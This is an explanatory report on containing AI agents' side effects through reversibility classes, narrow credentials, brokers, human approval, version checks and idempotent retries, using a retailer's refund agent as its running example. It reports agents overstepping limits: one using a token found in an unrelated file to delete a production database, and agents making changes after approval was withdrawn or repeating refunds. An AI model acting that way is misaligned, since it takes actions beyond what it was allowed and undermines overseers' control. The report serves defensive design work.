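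A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the backup works and the same action cannot delete it. Grigorev and Crane both had backups that disappeared from view along with their databases. The retailer could also change the tool to hide a record for 30 days before deleting it, during which the harness could restore the record by itself. This would help with mistaken deletions, but the retailer would have to explain the delay to a customer who had asked it to erase their data.

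### Reversibility and severity

A class describes how far someone can undo an action, not how much harm it does. Mistaken refunds of $60 and $6,000 are in the same class because undoing either one depends on the customer agreeing to return the money. An email that thanks a customer for their patience is R4, and so is one that sends a stranger the customer's address and order history. If the agent wrongly writes in a note that a customer committed fraud, the harness can restore the old text in a second, but a clerk may already have turned the customer away.

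Some schemes combine the two questions. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, sort tools into low, medium and high risk. A tool is high-risk if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer something of value, and borderline tools get the higher label. This is simple and cautious, but a supervisor who sees "high" cannot tell which of the three criteria the tool met, and each calls for a different precaution. The label also applies to the tool rather than to each use of it, so a $60 refund gets the same label as a $6,000 one.

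Waghmare and Sufi don't include severity in their classes and leave it to other limits. The retailer could record the amount of money, the number of people affected and the sensitivity of the data alongside each class. It should also track running totals, because a thousand mistaken refunds of $60 add up to $60,000.

Whether a call is safe to repeat is also a separate question. If the payment company's confirmation of the $60 refund gets lost and the agent tries again, the customer may receive $120, unless the company recognises the second request as a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov argue that properties like this do not fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deleting a record is hard to undo, but the agent can safely repeat it. Adding one to a stock count is easy to undo, but a repeated call would leave the count too high.

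Kang and colleagues tested a program that used reversibility alone to decide which changes to block. It refused any call that would change something and had a reversibility score below 0.80. In simulated airline customer service, four of six models did better with the program, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated retail, five of the six did worse, and the largest drop was from 0.455 to 0.213. These task scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the refusals may have been right. But a shop's customers often want something hard to reverse, such as a refund, and an agent that refuses all such requests cannot do much of its job.

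## How can side-effect classes decide environments and credentials?

The retailer can settle what the refund agent may do by combining the side-effect classes with separate environments and narrow credentials. It gives every credential a ceiling, the highest class of action that the credential permits. A tool call then runs only if it meets four conditions:

1. The credential belongs to the environment where the call would run.
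2. The credential covers the operation and the resource, such as refunds on order 1042.
3. The credential has not expired.
4. The credential's ceiling is at or above the call's class.

The software refuses a call that fails any of the first three conditions. If a call fails only the fourth, the software sends it to a person for approval. A supervisor can judge whether a customer deserves $60, but has no good reason to let a staging password work in production.

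The ceiling cannot replace the second condition. The classes form a single scale, so a credential limited only by a ceiling of R4 would permit every action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes and gives each agent a permitted set and a prohibited set instead of a ceiling. For example, a bank could let an agent draft a regulatory filing but prohibit it from submitting one.

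Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default for each of their classes. The agent may take R0 actions freely, and R1 actions if it notifies someone afterwards. R2 actions need approval or a budget that someone approved in advance, and R3 actions need approval every time. The agent should never take an R4 action on its own, though a person may authorise one. Their software is simpler, requiring approval before any action from R2 to R4 and leaving R0 and R1 to the application's existing rules.

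Companies can write such rules in a language that a program enforces. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses the example of a refund tool, with a rule that permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is less than $500. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides one that permits it. A rule can easily differ from what its author wanted. In this example, the stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule would stop John from refunding exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but the opposite mistake would allow refunds that should be blocked, so the retailer should test its rules as well as its agent.

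### The same call in two environments

A call's class depends on where it runs. If the refund agent sends an email in the sandbox, the mail catcher keeps the message and the script later deletes it, so the call is R1. The same call in production is R4. Waghmare and Sufi let a company lower a class for an environment if it records the reason, unless the call still discloses something. A caught email qualifies because nobody outside the company receives it.

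Refunds and deletions also drop to R1 in the sandbox, since the script can rebuild the sandbox from its starting copy. So no call in a properly sealed sandbox is above R1. If the team can identify a call above R1, the sandbox still has a connection to the outside.

A team can easily treat an R4 call as though it were R1, as one did in a case described in *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co. The team's staging environment had a copied database, a mock payment account and invented customers, but its email tool used the production key for Mailgun, an email company. A developer had put the key there "just for the afternoon", because the test service allowed only five emails an hour, and then forgot about it. During a rehearsal, the agent sent a payment reminder to a real former customer, whose address came from an old export, and the customer replied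 three minutes later. The story is second-hand and the team is unnamed, but it is plausible.

### A permission table for the refund agent

The table applies the rule to the refund agent's six tools. Each cell gives the call's class, the credential and its lifetime, the limit, and who approves. The numbers are illustrative.

| Tool | Sandbox | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | R0. Branch password, 1 hour. No limit. No approval | R0. Staging read-only login, 1 day. No limit. No approval | R0. Task token, 15 minutes. 20 orders per complaint. No approval |
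| Draft a reply | R1. Sandbox support-desk login, 1 hour. No limit. No approval | R1. Staging support-desk login, 1 day. 200 drafts. No approval | R1. Task token, 15 minutes. 3 drafts per complaint. No approval |
| Edit a customer note | R1. Branch password, 1 hour. No limit. No approval | R1. Staging notes login, 1 day. 50 edits. No approval | R1. Task token, 15 minutes. 2 edits per complaint. No approval, but staff get a notice |
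| Issue a refund | R1. Sandbox's own test payment key, 1 hour. No limit. No approval | R2. Shared test payment key, 1 day. 50 test refunds. Approved in advance | R3. One-use permit, 10 minutes. One refund, up to the price paid. Supervisor, or manager above $200 |
| Send an email | R1. Mail-catcher login, 1 hour. No limit. No approval | R1. Shared mail-catcher login, 1 day. 200 messages. No approval | R4. One-use permit, 10 minutes. One message to the address on the order. Supervisor |
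| Delete a customer record | R1. Branch password, 1 hour. No limit. No approval | R3. One-use permit, 10 minutes. One test record. Staging's owner | R4. No credential for the agent. Staff delete records with their own logins |

Staging has stricter limits than the sandbox because colleagues share it. An agent might delete a test customer that someone else's test needs, and rebuilding staging would destroy everyone's work.

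In production, the agent holds only a task token, which gives access only to the credential broker. The broker holds the passwords and keys that the real services require. The token lists five operations on one order and its customer, not including deletion, and allows side effects only up to class R1.

### One refund and one deletion

The complaint about the cracked kettle arrives at 10:00, and the harness obtains a task token for order 1042 that expires at 10:15.

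1. The agent reads the order. This is R0, so the broker passes the request to a read-only copy of the database.
2. The agent drafts a reply and adds a line to the customer note. The harness saves the old text first, which keeps the edit at R1, and the broker lets both calls through.
3. The agent asks to refund $60. The token is for production, covers refunds on this order and is still valid, but a refund is R3. The call fails only the fourth condition, so the broker asks the supervisor.
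4. The supervisor sees the customer's message, the price paid, any earlier refunds and a warning that only the customer can return the money. She approves, and the broker creates a permit for one refund of $60 on order 1042, with a ceiling of R3.
5. The harness submits the call again with the permit. All four conditions now hold. The broker attaches the live payment key, sends the request and marks the permit as used. The agent receives the payment company's confirmation but never sees the key.

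The rule still applies after the supervisor approves the refund. The approval creates a credential that satisfies the rule for $60, but not for $600. If the agent loses the confirmation and repeats the call, the used credential will not work again. The broker must still check that nobody else has refunded the order in the meantime.

Now suppose the agent notices a second account for the same customer, under a different spelling, and decides to delete it as a duplicate. The broker refuses without asking the supervisor, because the task token doesn't cover deletion. The agent might then look for another way, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Here it could find only the task token and perhaps a password from yesterday's rehearsal, which has expired and only ever opened a masked copy. The deletion fails whatever the agent believes about the account, and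 the agent can at most add a line to the customer note asking staff to merge the two.

### Where to enforce the rule

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compared six places where software can check a call, from right beside the model to inside the service that receives the request. A check near the model has the most information about the task, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. A check inside the service is hard to bypass but has little information about the task. An email service, for instance, sees a valid token and an outside address. Without more information, it has to allow every such email or refuse them all. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, and five would suit the retailer:

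- **Separate accounts for each environment.** If staging has its own cloud account, a staging key cannot open production records, even if someone gave the key too much scope.
- **A read-only replica.** This is a copy of the production database that updates continually but accepts no changes from its readers. The agent can look up live orders there without being able to damage them, though the newest changes may take a moment to appear.
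- **Short-lived tokens.** A token that the agent finds in a file three weeks later no longer works. Expiry does nothing against a quick mistake, since the agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds to delete the database and a task token lasts 15 minutes.
- **A credential broker.** It checks each request before attaching a key. AWS sells a gateway that checks requests in a similar position, outside the agent's own code. It can only check calls that pass through it, so network rules have to block the other routes.
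- **Tools that refuse to load in the wrong environment.** Each tool carries a signed list of the environments where it may run. The team's release process sets the agent's environment, and a production-only tool stops a staging agent from starting.

tianpan.co proposes the signed list and argues against writing "(STAGING)" in a tool's description, since people copy descriptions from one environment to another and forget to change them. But a signed list would not have caught the Mailgun key. The email tool was allowed in staging, and only its key was wrong. The post's other checks would have caught it. One compares a fingerprint of each key, a short code computed from it, with the keys that belong in that environment. Another runs every tool with test inputs and records where the requests go. The unnamed team reportedly found two more mistakes this way, one of which was a staging tool posting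 to the company's real alerts channel.

The harness can also hide a tool until the agent needs it. Iyer and Babu tested a program that shows a high-risk tool only when it is a necessary next step and a trusted source has recorded the authorisation. Agents could not call hidden tools, but the protection failed when ordinary text could set the authorisation record. This could easily happen by accident at a refund desk, where a customer may write that "your colleague already approved my refund". Approval has to come from the supervisor's screen, not from anything the agent reads or writes.

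### What a credential proves

The broker still has to identify itself to the database, the payment company and the email company. Surapani and colleagues compare the kinds of credential it could use, and the table covers the four most relevant.

| Credential | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static key, a fixed secret | The sender has the key | Whether the sender is the intended program. The key usually works until someone cancels it |
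| Delegated token, issued on a user's behalf | Someone granted access to certain operations for a limited time | Which task the access was for |
| Proof-of-possession token, tied to a second secret that never travels with it | The sender also controls that second secret, so a copied token is useless alone | Whether the rightful sender chose the right action |
| Workload identity, issued to a running program by its platform | Which program is calling | Which user or task the program is working for |

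Workload identities and delegated tokens work better together. A workload identity can show that the request comes from the retailer's broker, and a delegated token can limit the broker to refunds.

None of the four proves anything about the agent's purpose. If the agent misreads order 1042 as 1024, a refund token with no order number in it remains valid, so the payment company can verify the token and still refund the wrong customer.

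Rich Authorization Requests, a published standard for delegated tokens, lets a token carry structured details, such as an order number and an amount. Somebody then has to turn "deal with this complaint" into those details. Surapani and colleagues point out that if the language model does this, it is writing its own permissions. For simple tasks, the retailer can avoid the problem by having the harness copy the order number from the complaint form. But a request such as "sort out everything this customer is unhappy about" has no form to copy from, and Surapani and colleagues found no accepted way to turn such a request into a precise permission.

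### A test of a credential vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a test they ran on 27 September 2026 of a credential broker made by their employer, Corvic. An agent's code names a connector, which is a stored link to one outside service, and Corvic's vault adds the key to requests for that service's address.

The researchers ran two experiments from inside the agent's environment, one with a connector to FRED, a source of economic data, and one with a connector to GitHub. Their code looked for the key in environment variables, in the usual files and in its own outgoing requests. It also contacted unrelated services, including "echo" websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would send the key to the wrong place. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.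 They included a call that should succeed, because a machine with no network connection would have passed most of the other probes.

All 16 probes, in seven areas of security, gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the authenticated call, and the key did not appear anywhere the code searched. But the other of the two connectors, FRED, did not work, because the vault put the key in the request's header and FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately because it disclosed nothing, so the security score was still perfect.

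Sixteen probes of one product on one day are a basic check that the vault works as designed, and the researchers do not claim more. For example, they did not test redirected requests or token renewal.

They also scored eight threats out of 25, with and without the vault. With the vault, the score for pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, but the smaller drop makes sense because a vault hides a key without limiting what the key can do.

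### Two precedents

Replit now uses a similar arrangement. According to its documentation, each application has a development database and a production database. The agent can edit the development database but can only read the production one, through a replica. Both environments use a setting named DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions. Changes to the production database's structure take effect only after the user publishes the application and approves them. A person who wants to edit live rows must turn on editing manually.

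But this design protects only the database that Replit manages. Users can also connect an application to an external database by saving its address in the application's settings. If that address comes with full write access, the agent can probably change live data there, as the agent in the Supabase case did.

The other precedent comes from training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, sets out which environment a web agent may use at each stage of its development:

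| Stage | Environment | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | Recorded sessions | No | No |
| Learning from preferences | Recorded sessions and pairs of good and bad actions | No | No |
| Practice with rewards | Sandbox or mock services | No | No |
| Staging test | Dry run | No | Maybe |
| Production | Live system | Only with limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

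Verma's reason is that an agent in the practice stage learns by trying things, including actions that nobody expected. On a live site, it might press a delete button thousands of times overnight. Verma's rule is a practitioner's and not an experimental result, but it supports the same arrangement as the side-effect classes, in which the retailer's sandbox has no irreversible actions and production allows them only with a narrow credential and a person's approval.

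### Where the scheme is weak

#### Services with broad tokens

Some services offer only tokens that allow more than the task needs, which was Crane's complaint about Railway. A broker can compensate by accepting only a narrow set of requests. For example, it could hold a key that controls a whole hosting account but refuse everything except a change to one web domain. This works only as long as nobody else gets the key, because it still controls the whole account. The retailer could also open a separate account that contains only what the agent needs. If neither option is practical, an employee should perform the action.

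#### Tools that span several classes

Calls to a tool that runs any database command can fall in any class from R0 to R4. Rules that classify each call by its arguments help, but they are harder to test than they seem. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules, and every call got the expected class. However, they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

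Language models can suggest side-effect classes for tools, but their labels need checking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label what 100 unfamiliar tools do. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. The model's full set of labels matched people's for 69.0% of the tools, and its main label matched for 90.0%. The model saw only each tool's description, not the arguments of a particular call.

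Splitting the tool is safer. The retailer could replace the general database tool with one that looks up an order by its number, using a read-only login. If the classifier then makes a mistake, the login still cannot change anything.

#### Small actions that add up

The permission table allows two note edits per complaint without approval. If the retailer receives 200 complaints a day, an agent that misidentifies fraud could label 200 customers a day as suspects, and every edit would be a permitted R1 action. A daily limit would help, but a Cedar rule evaluates one request at a time, so other software would have to count the edits and supply the total with each request.

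Counting does not catch steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the final request shows that the file contains forbidden data.

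Surapani and colleagues assessed ten families of mechanism against seven requirements, one of which was to limit such combinations based on the original task. This was the only requirement that no family covered more than partially. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files came from which data. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden result fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. These results are promising, but the monitor needs a record of every step, and many tools in a real office don't keep one.

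### Approval fatigue

The scheme relies on a supervisor who reads each request before approving it. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the session guard sent about 1.7 approval requests per retail task. At that rate, 200 complaints a day would give her about 340 requests to read.

Programmers who face this many requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a programming task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier that reviews commands blocked 89%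 of the same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison because it was announcing the classifier as the new default. The testers knew they were in a study and had none of their own systems at risk, which may have made them less careful than a supervisor whose employer's money was at stake. But these caveats do not easily explain the decline over a session. The classifier still missed one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

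*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that requests approval for 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that requests it for five, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

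Better prompts help, at a price. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
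| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, since the estimate ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best design, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, the supervisor's 340 requests would take her more than three hours a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. The side-effect classes could supply that information directly.

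When people set rules for an agent in advance, they tend to postpone the decision. Yan recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action separately (10.9 instead of 18.0), but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, a permission table with "ask" in most of its cells leaves most decisions to a tired person.

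*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. For the retailer, this means approving some production actions in advance, although Waghmare and Sufi's defaults would have a person approve each one. The retailer could let the agent issue refunds of up to $30 each without asking, up to a total of $1,500 a day. On a day with many small claims, this would save the supervisor at least 50 requests, and the retailer could lose at most $1,500 that day. It could also approve the wording of its standard emails once and have the harness fill in the order number and address, so the agent chooses only which email to send. An apology would still be R4, and the agent could still send it to someone who wasn't owed one, but it could not put another customer's address in the text.

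## How does a rehearsed change reach production safely?

A rehearsal leaves production unchanged. The agent has edited orders in a database branch, and the retailer now has to make the same edits on its live systems, a step called promotion. It can have the agent repeat the whole task with live tools, or it can apply the changes the harness recorded during the rehearsal.

### Run the agent again, or apply the record?

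An agent that succeeded in rehearsal may act differently on the live system because agents vary from run to run. It may even give users contradictory information, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variation by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them.

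Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", which finds the same contact. The models were also older. But if the argument is an invoice number or an amount, a difference can affect the wrong customer or change the size of a loss, so a supervisor who approves a rehearsal has not seen what a second run will do.

Engineers who use Terraform, the program in the DataTalks.Club accident, already choose between these routes. If they save a plan and apply it later, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. If they apply without a saved plan, Terraform creates a new one and prompts them to approve it, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains.

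A recorded change doesn't reflect later events. If a customer writes at noon to say that the kettle works after all, the record still contains the refund. The retailer could run the agent again in a fresh branch shortly before promotion and compare the two lists of changes. The supervisor would then need to read only the differences.

### What the record must hold

Suppose the retailer also supplies cafés, which pay by invoice. At 10:00 the agent searches a branch for invoices that are more than six months overdue and writes off 312 of them, meaning that the retailer no longer expects the money. The record needs five parts:

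- **Operation:** change an invoice's status.
- **Arguments:** the new status, "written off", and the reason, "uncollectable".
- **Affected rows:** the 312 invoice numbers, each with its old and new status.
- **Versions of the data read:** many systems keep a number on each row that goes up with every change. The record might show that invoice 2207 was at version 7.
- **Expected result:** 312 invoices change status, and nothing else changes.

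The record has to list the invoices themselves, not the search that found them, because running the search again at 14:00 could find invoices that nobody has reviewed. The record should also contain only the fields that changed. The rehearsal used a masked copy, so copying whole rows back could replace real customers' names with invented ones. References to outside services need replacing too. The test payment for order 1042 has its own reference number, and a live refund must use the real payment's number.

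A program can review each record before the supervisor does. It could reject any that touches a customer's bank details or changes more rows than the task should.

### Nine invoices paid by 14:00

The supervisor approves the list at 14:00. Since 10:00, nine of the cafés have paid, and a clerk has marked their invoices as paid. What happens next depends on whether the software compares versions:

| Version check | Write-offs applied | The nine paid invoices |
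|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | The software replaces "paid" with "written off" |
| On each row | 303 | The software refuses these nine changes and reports them |
| All or nothing | 0 | They stay paid, but the other 303 need a new rehearsal or a new list |

A row check is a condition inside the command, such as "write off invoice 2207 if it is still at version 7." If a payment has moved the invoice to version 8, the command matches no row and changes nothing. The database checks the version and writes the change in one step, so no payment can change the invoice between the check and the write.

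Git4Data, the branching system from Gou and colleagues, has three similar settings for a row that has changed in both the branch and the live table. ACCEPT uses the branch's row, SKIP keeps the live row, and FAIL cancels the merge. On these invoices, they would give the three results shown in the table. Merging 1,000 changed rows into a 100 GB table took 0.35 seconds. Gou and colleagues warn against replacing the live table with the branch, because that discards everything written to it since the branch began, including payments on invoices the agent never touched.

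Checking only the rows that the agent changed can miss changes to other data it relied on. If the clerk records payments in a separate table, the invoice rows stay at their old versions and all 312 pass the check. The software therefore has to check the versions of everything the agent relied on, including the payments.

All-or-nothing checks become impractical as the delay after the rehearsal grows. At nine payments every four hours, the chance that nobody pays is 69% in the first ten minutes but only about 1 in 8,000 over the full four hours. These checks suit changes that make sense only together, such as moving stock between two warehouses. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes Bauplan, a data platform that merges a finished branch in one step and merges nothing if the run fails, so nobody reads a new table alongside an outdated one.

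Terraform rejects an entire saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. According to a forum answer, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a saved plan includes an identifier and a serial number from the state file, and Terraform compares both with the latest state before applying the plan. If Grigorev had saved a plan to delete the duplicates before the old state file replaced the new one, this check should have stopped Terraform from applying it.

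### When the approval lapses but the data stays the same

Suppose the software queues the approved write-offs for 15:00. At 14:30 the finance director withdraws approval because a debt collector has offered to buy the debts. The 303 unpaid invoices haven't changed, so every version check passes.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation to prevent this. The service that makes the change checks the approval in the same step, and five conditions must hold at that moment:

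1. Nobody has withdrawn the approval.
2. The facts it relied on, such as the invoice's version, are still true.
3. Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
4. The request matches the approved action exactly, including its target and content.
5. Nobody has cancelled the line of work that produced the request.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still valid. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version and later revokes it. If the software checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether version 8 was ever approved, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

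Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about such failures in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the script the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the set does not show how common the problem is.

#### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

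Santos-Grueiro also gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing records on a service. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each run, the test program withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service itself did not check whether the change was still allowed. Anthropic's service refused some of Claude Fable 5's runs, so its row counts only the runs that were answered.

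| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked for one. It checked the status in 34 of 36 runs, while the others checked in fewer than half. No agent can react to a withdrawal that comes after its last check, so the service has to check as well.

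With the service's check switched on, no unauthorised change went through, but this result was guaranteed because the experiment judged changes by the same rule that the service enforced. A programming test was more informative because it examined whether agents could still do useful work. GPT, Fable and Sonnet had to publish a bug fix after someone had revoked their approval for production without telling them. A service that checked only versions published all 12 fixes. With the approval check, it published none to production, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent instead used a separately approved staging site that its instructions had named. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

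Version checks can also be too strict. When models requested two changes to the same ticket, both approved for version 7, the first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. Approving both as a single change would avoid this.

If approvals and invoices are on separate systems, the invoice system cannot check both in one step. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a reservation that works once, for one exact change, and soon expires. The director can't stop a write-off while its reservation is valid, so a short lifetime is safer, although the reservation may then expire before a slow system can use it.

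#### Tokens tied to one action and its data

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) puts similar conditions into the credential itself, using an authority-frontier framework that borrows from insurance. A program estimates how much an action could cost if it went wrong and reserves that amount from a fixed budget. It then issues a token with a fingerprint of the exact action, a fingerprint of the data used for the estimate, a maximum cost and an expiry time. If the data changes before the agent's request runs, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the token, and the token is void. The program must then make a new estimate or choose something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve.

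A single payment would void a token that covered all 312 write-offs, but a separate token for each would let 303 go through. The "frontier" is the share of actions the program releases at each budget size. In a test with three models on a real database, the program prevented every loss at a low budget, but partly because it refuses many risky actions at that level.

### A refund that times out after the money has moved

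The broker sends the $60 refund for order 1042. The payment company moves the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the broker. The broker can't distinguish this from a refund that never happened.

Trofimov and Novikov describe three mistakes software can make when the outcome of a refund is unknown. If it repeats the refund, the customer may be paid twice, for a total of $120. If it assumes the refund succeeded, it may report a payment that was never made. If it tries to reverse the refund, it may charge a customer who received nothing.

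An idempotency key removes the need to guess. It is a unique code that the sender attaches to a request, and the receiving service stores the result under that code. The retailer would use it like this:

1. The broker creates a key for this refund and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the request with the key. The money moves, and the confirmation is lost.
3. It sends the same request again with the same key.
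4. The payment company recognises the key and returns the original result, so the customer has $60.

The broker should keep the key, because an agent that restarts may generate a new one. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that an agent restored to an earlier state also often writes a subtly different request when it retries. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details. It may also delete a key after 24 hours and then treat a request with that key as new, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. If the connection fails on Friday and the broker recovers on Monday, the broker has to look up the refund before retrying.

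#### Limiting how often one approval can be used

A key does not prevent a duplicate refund if the agent gets a second permit. After the timeout, the agent might ask again to refund $60 on order 1042. If the broker finds the supervisor's approval on file and issues a new one-use permit with a new key, the payment company has no reason to treat the request as a repeat.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents repeat a request when the outcome of a high-risk action is uncertain. In 10,152 runs covering 282 such actions and three model families, agents repeated the request 39.8% of the time. They did so 58% of the time when the confirmation was lost and 46% of the time after a timeout. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new one for every repeated request.

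Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead. It stores the action, the supervisor's confirmation and the number of uses allowed, which for a refund would be one. Each use moves through three stages:

- **Issued:** the use is available. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record, not another use.
- **Prepared:** the software has claimed the use and assigned it an idempotency key. It does this in one database step before the call, so two copies of the agent cannot both claim it.
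- **Committed:** the service has confirmed the action.

After a crash, CapLease continues from "prepared" with the same key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software at various points in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate effects when the receiving service honoured the key. Duplicates did occur when the service ignored keys. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so a retailer doesn't need this kind of token.

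CapLease has to detect when two differently worded requests ask for the same action. Rules written for each tool cut the share of these matches it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. CapLease also treats a new confirmation from the supervisor as a new approval, so her screen should show when an earlier refund on the order is still unresolved.

### Delay and small batches

A change can be exact, current and approved, and still be wrong because the supervisor overlooked something. Delaying deletion, as with Railway's 48-hour wait or a 30-day wait for customer records, gives people time to notice the mistake. Staff need a list of pending deletions, or nobody will check them during the wait. The decision to delete may also be out of date by the time it takes effect. If the customer buys another kettle on day 20, the deletion program should detect that the record's version number has changed and stop.

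In a staged release, the software changes a few records first. It might write off ten of the 303 invoices and wait for the nightly accounting job before continuing. A small first batch quickly reveals a fault that affects every invoice, such as a wrong reason code, but is less useful for rare faults. Ten random invoices would include at least one with a problem about 65% of the time if 30 of the 303 had one, and about 26% of the time if only nine did. A first batch of 30 raises those chances to 96% and 61%. The retailer can improve the odds further by deliberately including awkward cases, such as invoices with partial payments.

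### When a sequence fails halfway

When a task uses several outside services, a later step can fail after earlier ones have taken effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a room and a car for a holiday, then emails the traveller to confirm. The program makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If every reservation succeeds, the program sends the email. If one fails, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations, starting with those that depend on earlier steps. *Cordon* (2026) similarly releases outside effects only after checking the whole job.

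Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer service with GPT-4.1, an older model, and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while ordinary compensation and most other methods completed at most 7%. Restoring a saved checkpoint completed 16 of 30, but restoring a checkpoint cannot unsend an email. In another test, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones. Real services fail far less often, so the retail test shows how the methods compare under stress rather than how many tasks a retailer would save.

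Compensation, such as cancelling a hotel booking, may not fully undo an action, because the hotel may charge a fee or the cancellation may fail. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 budget that successfully books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, which puts it over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. It could have avoided the loss by checking both prices before booking either.

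An agent should therefore look things up first, then take steps it can cancel, and leave irreversible steps until last. If two irreversible steps go to different companies, the retailer's software cannot guarantee that both happen or neither does. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's work may require changes to another's, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes. Few designs deal with these problems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

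### Undoing a change without erasing later work

Suppose the retailer discovers at 16:00 that it should not have written off the invoices. It could restore the database snapshot from just before the change, but this would also erase every order and payment since then.

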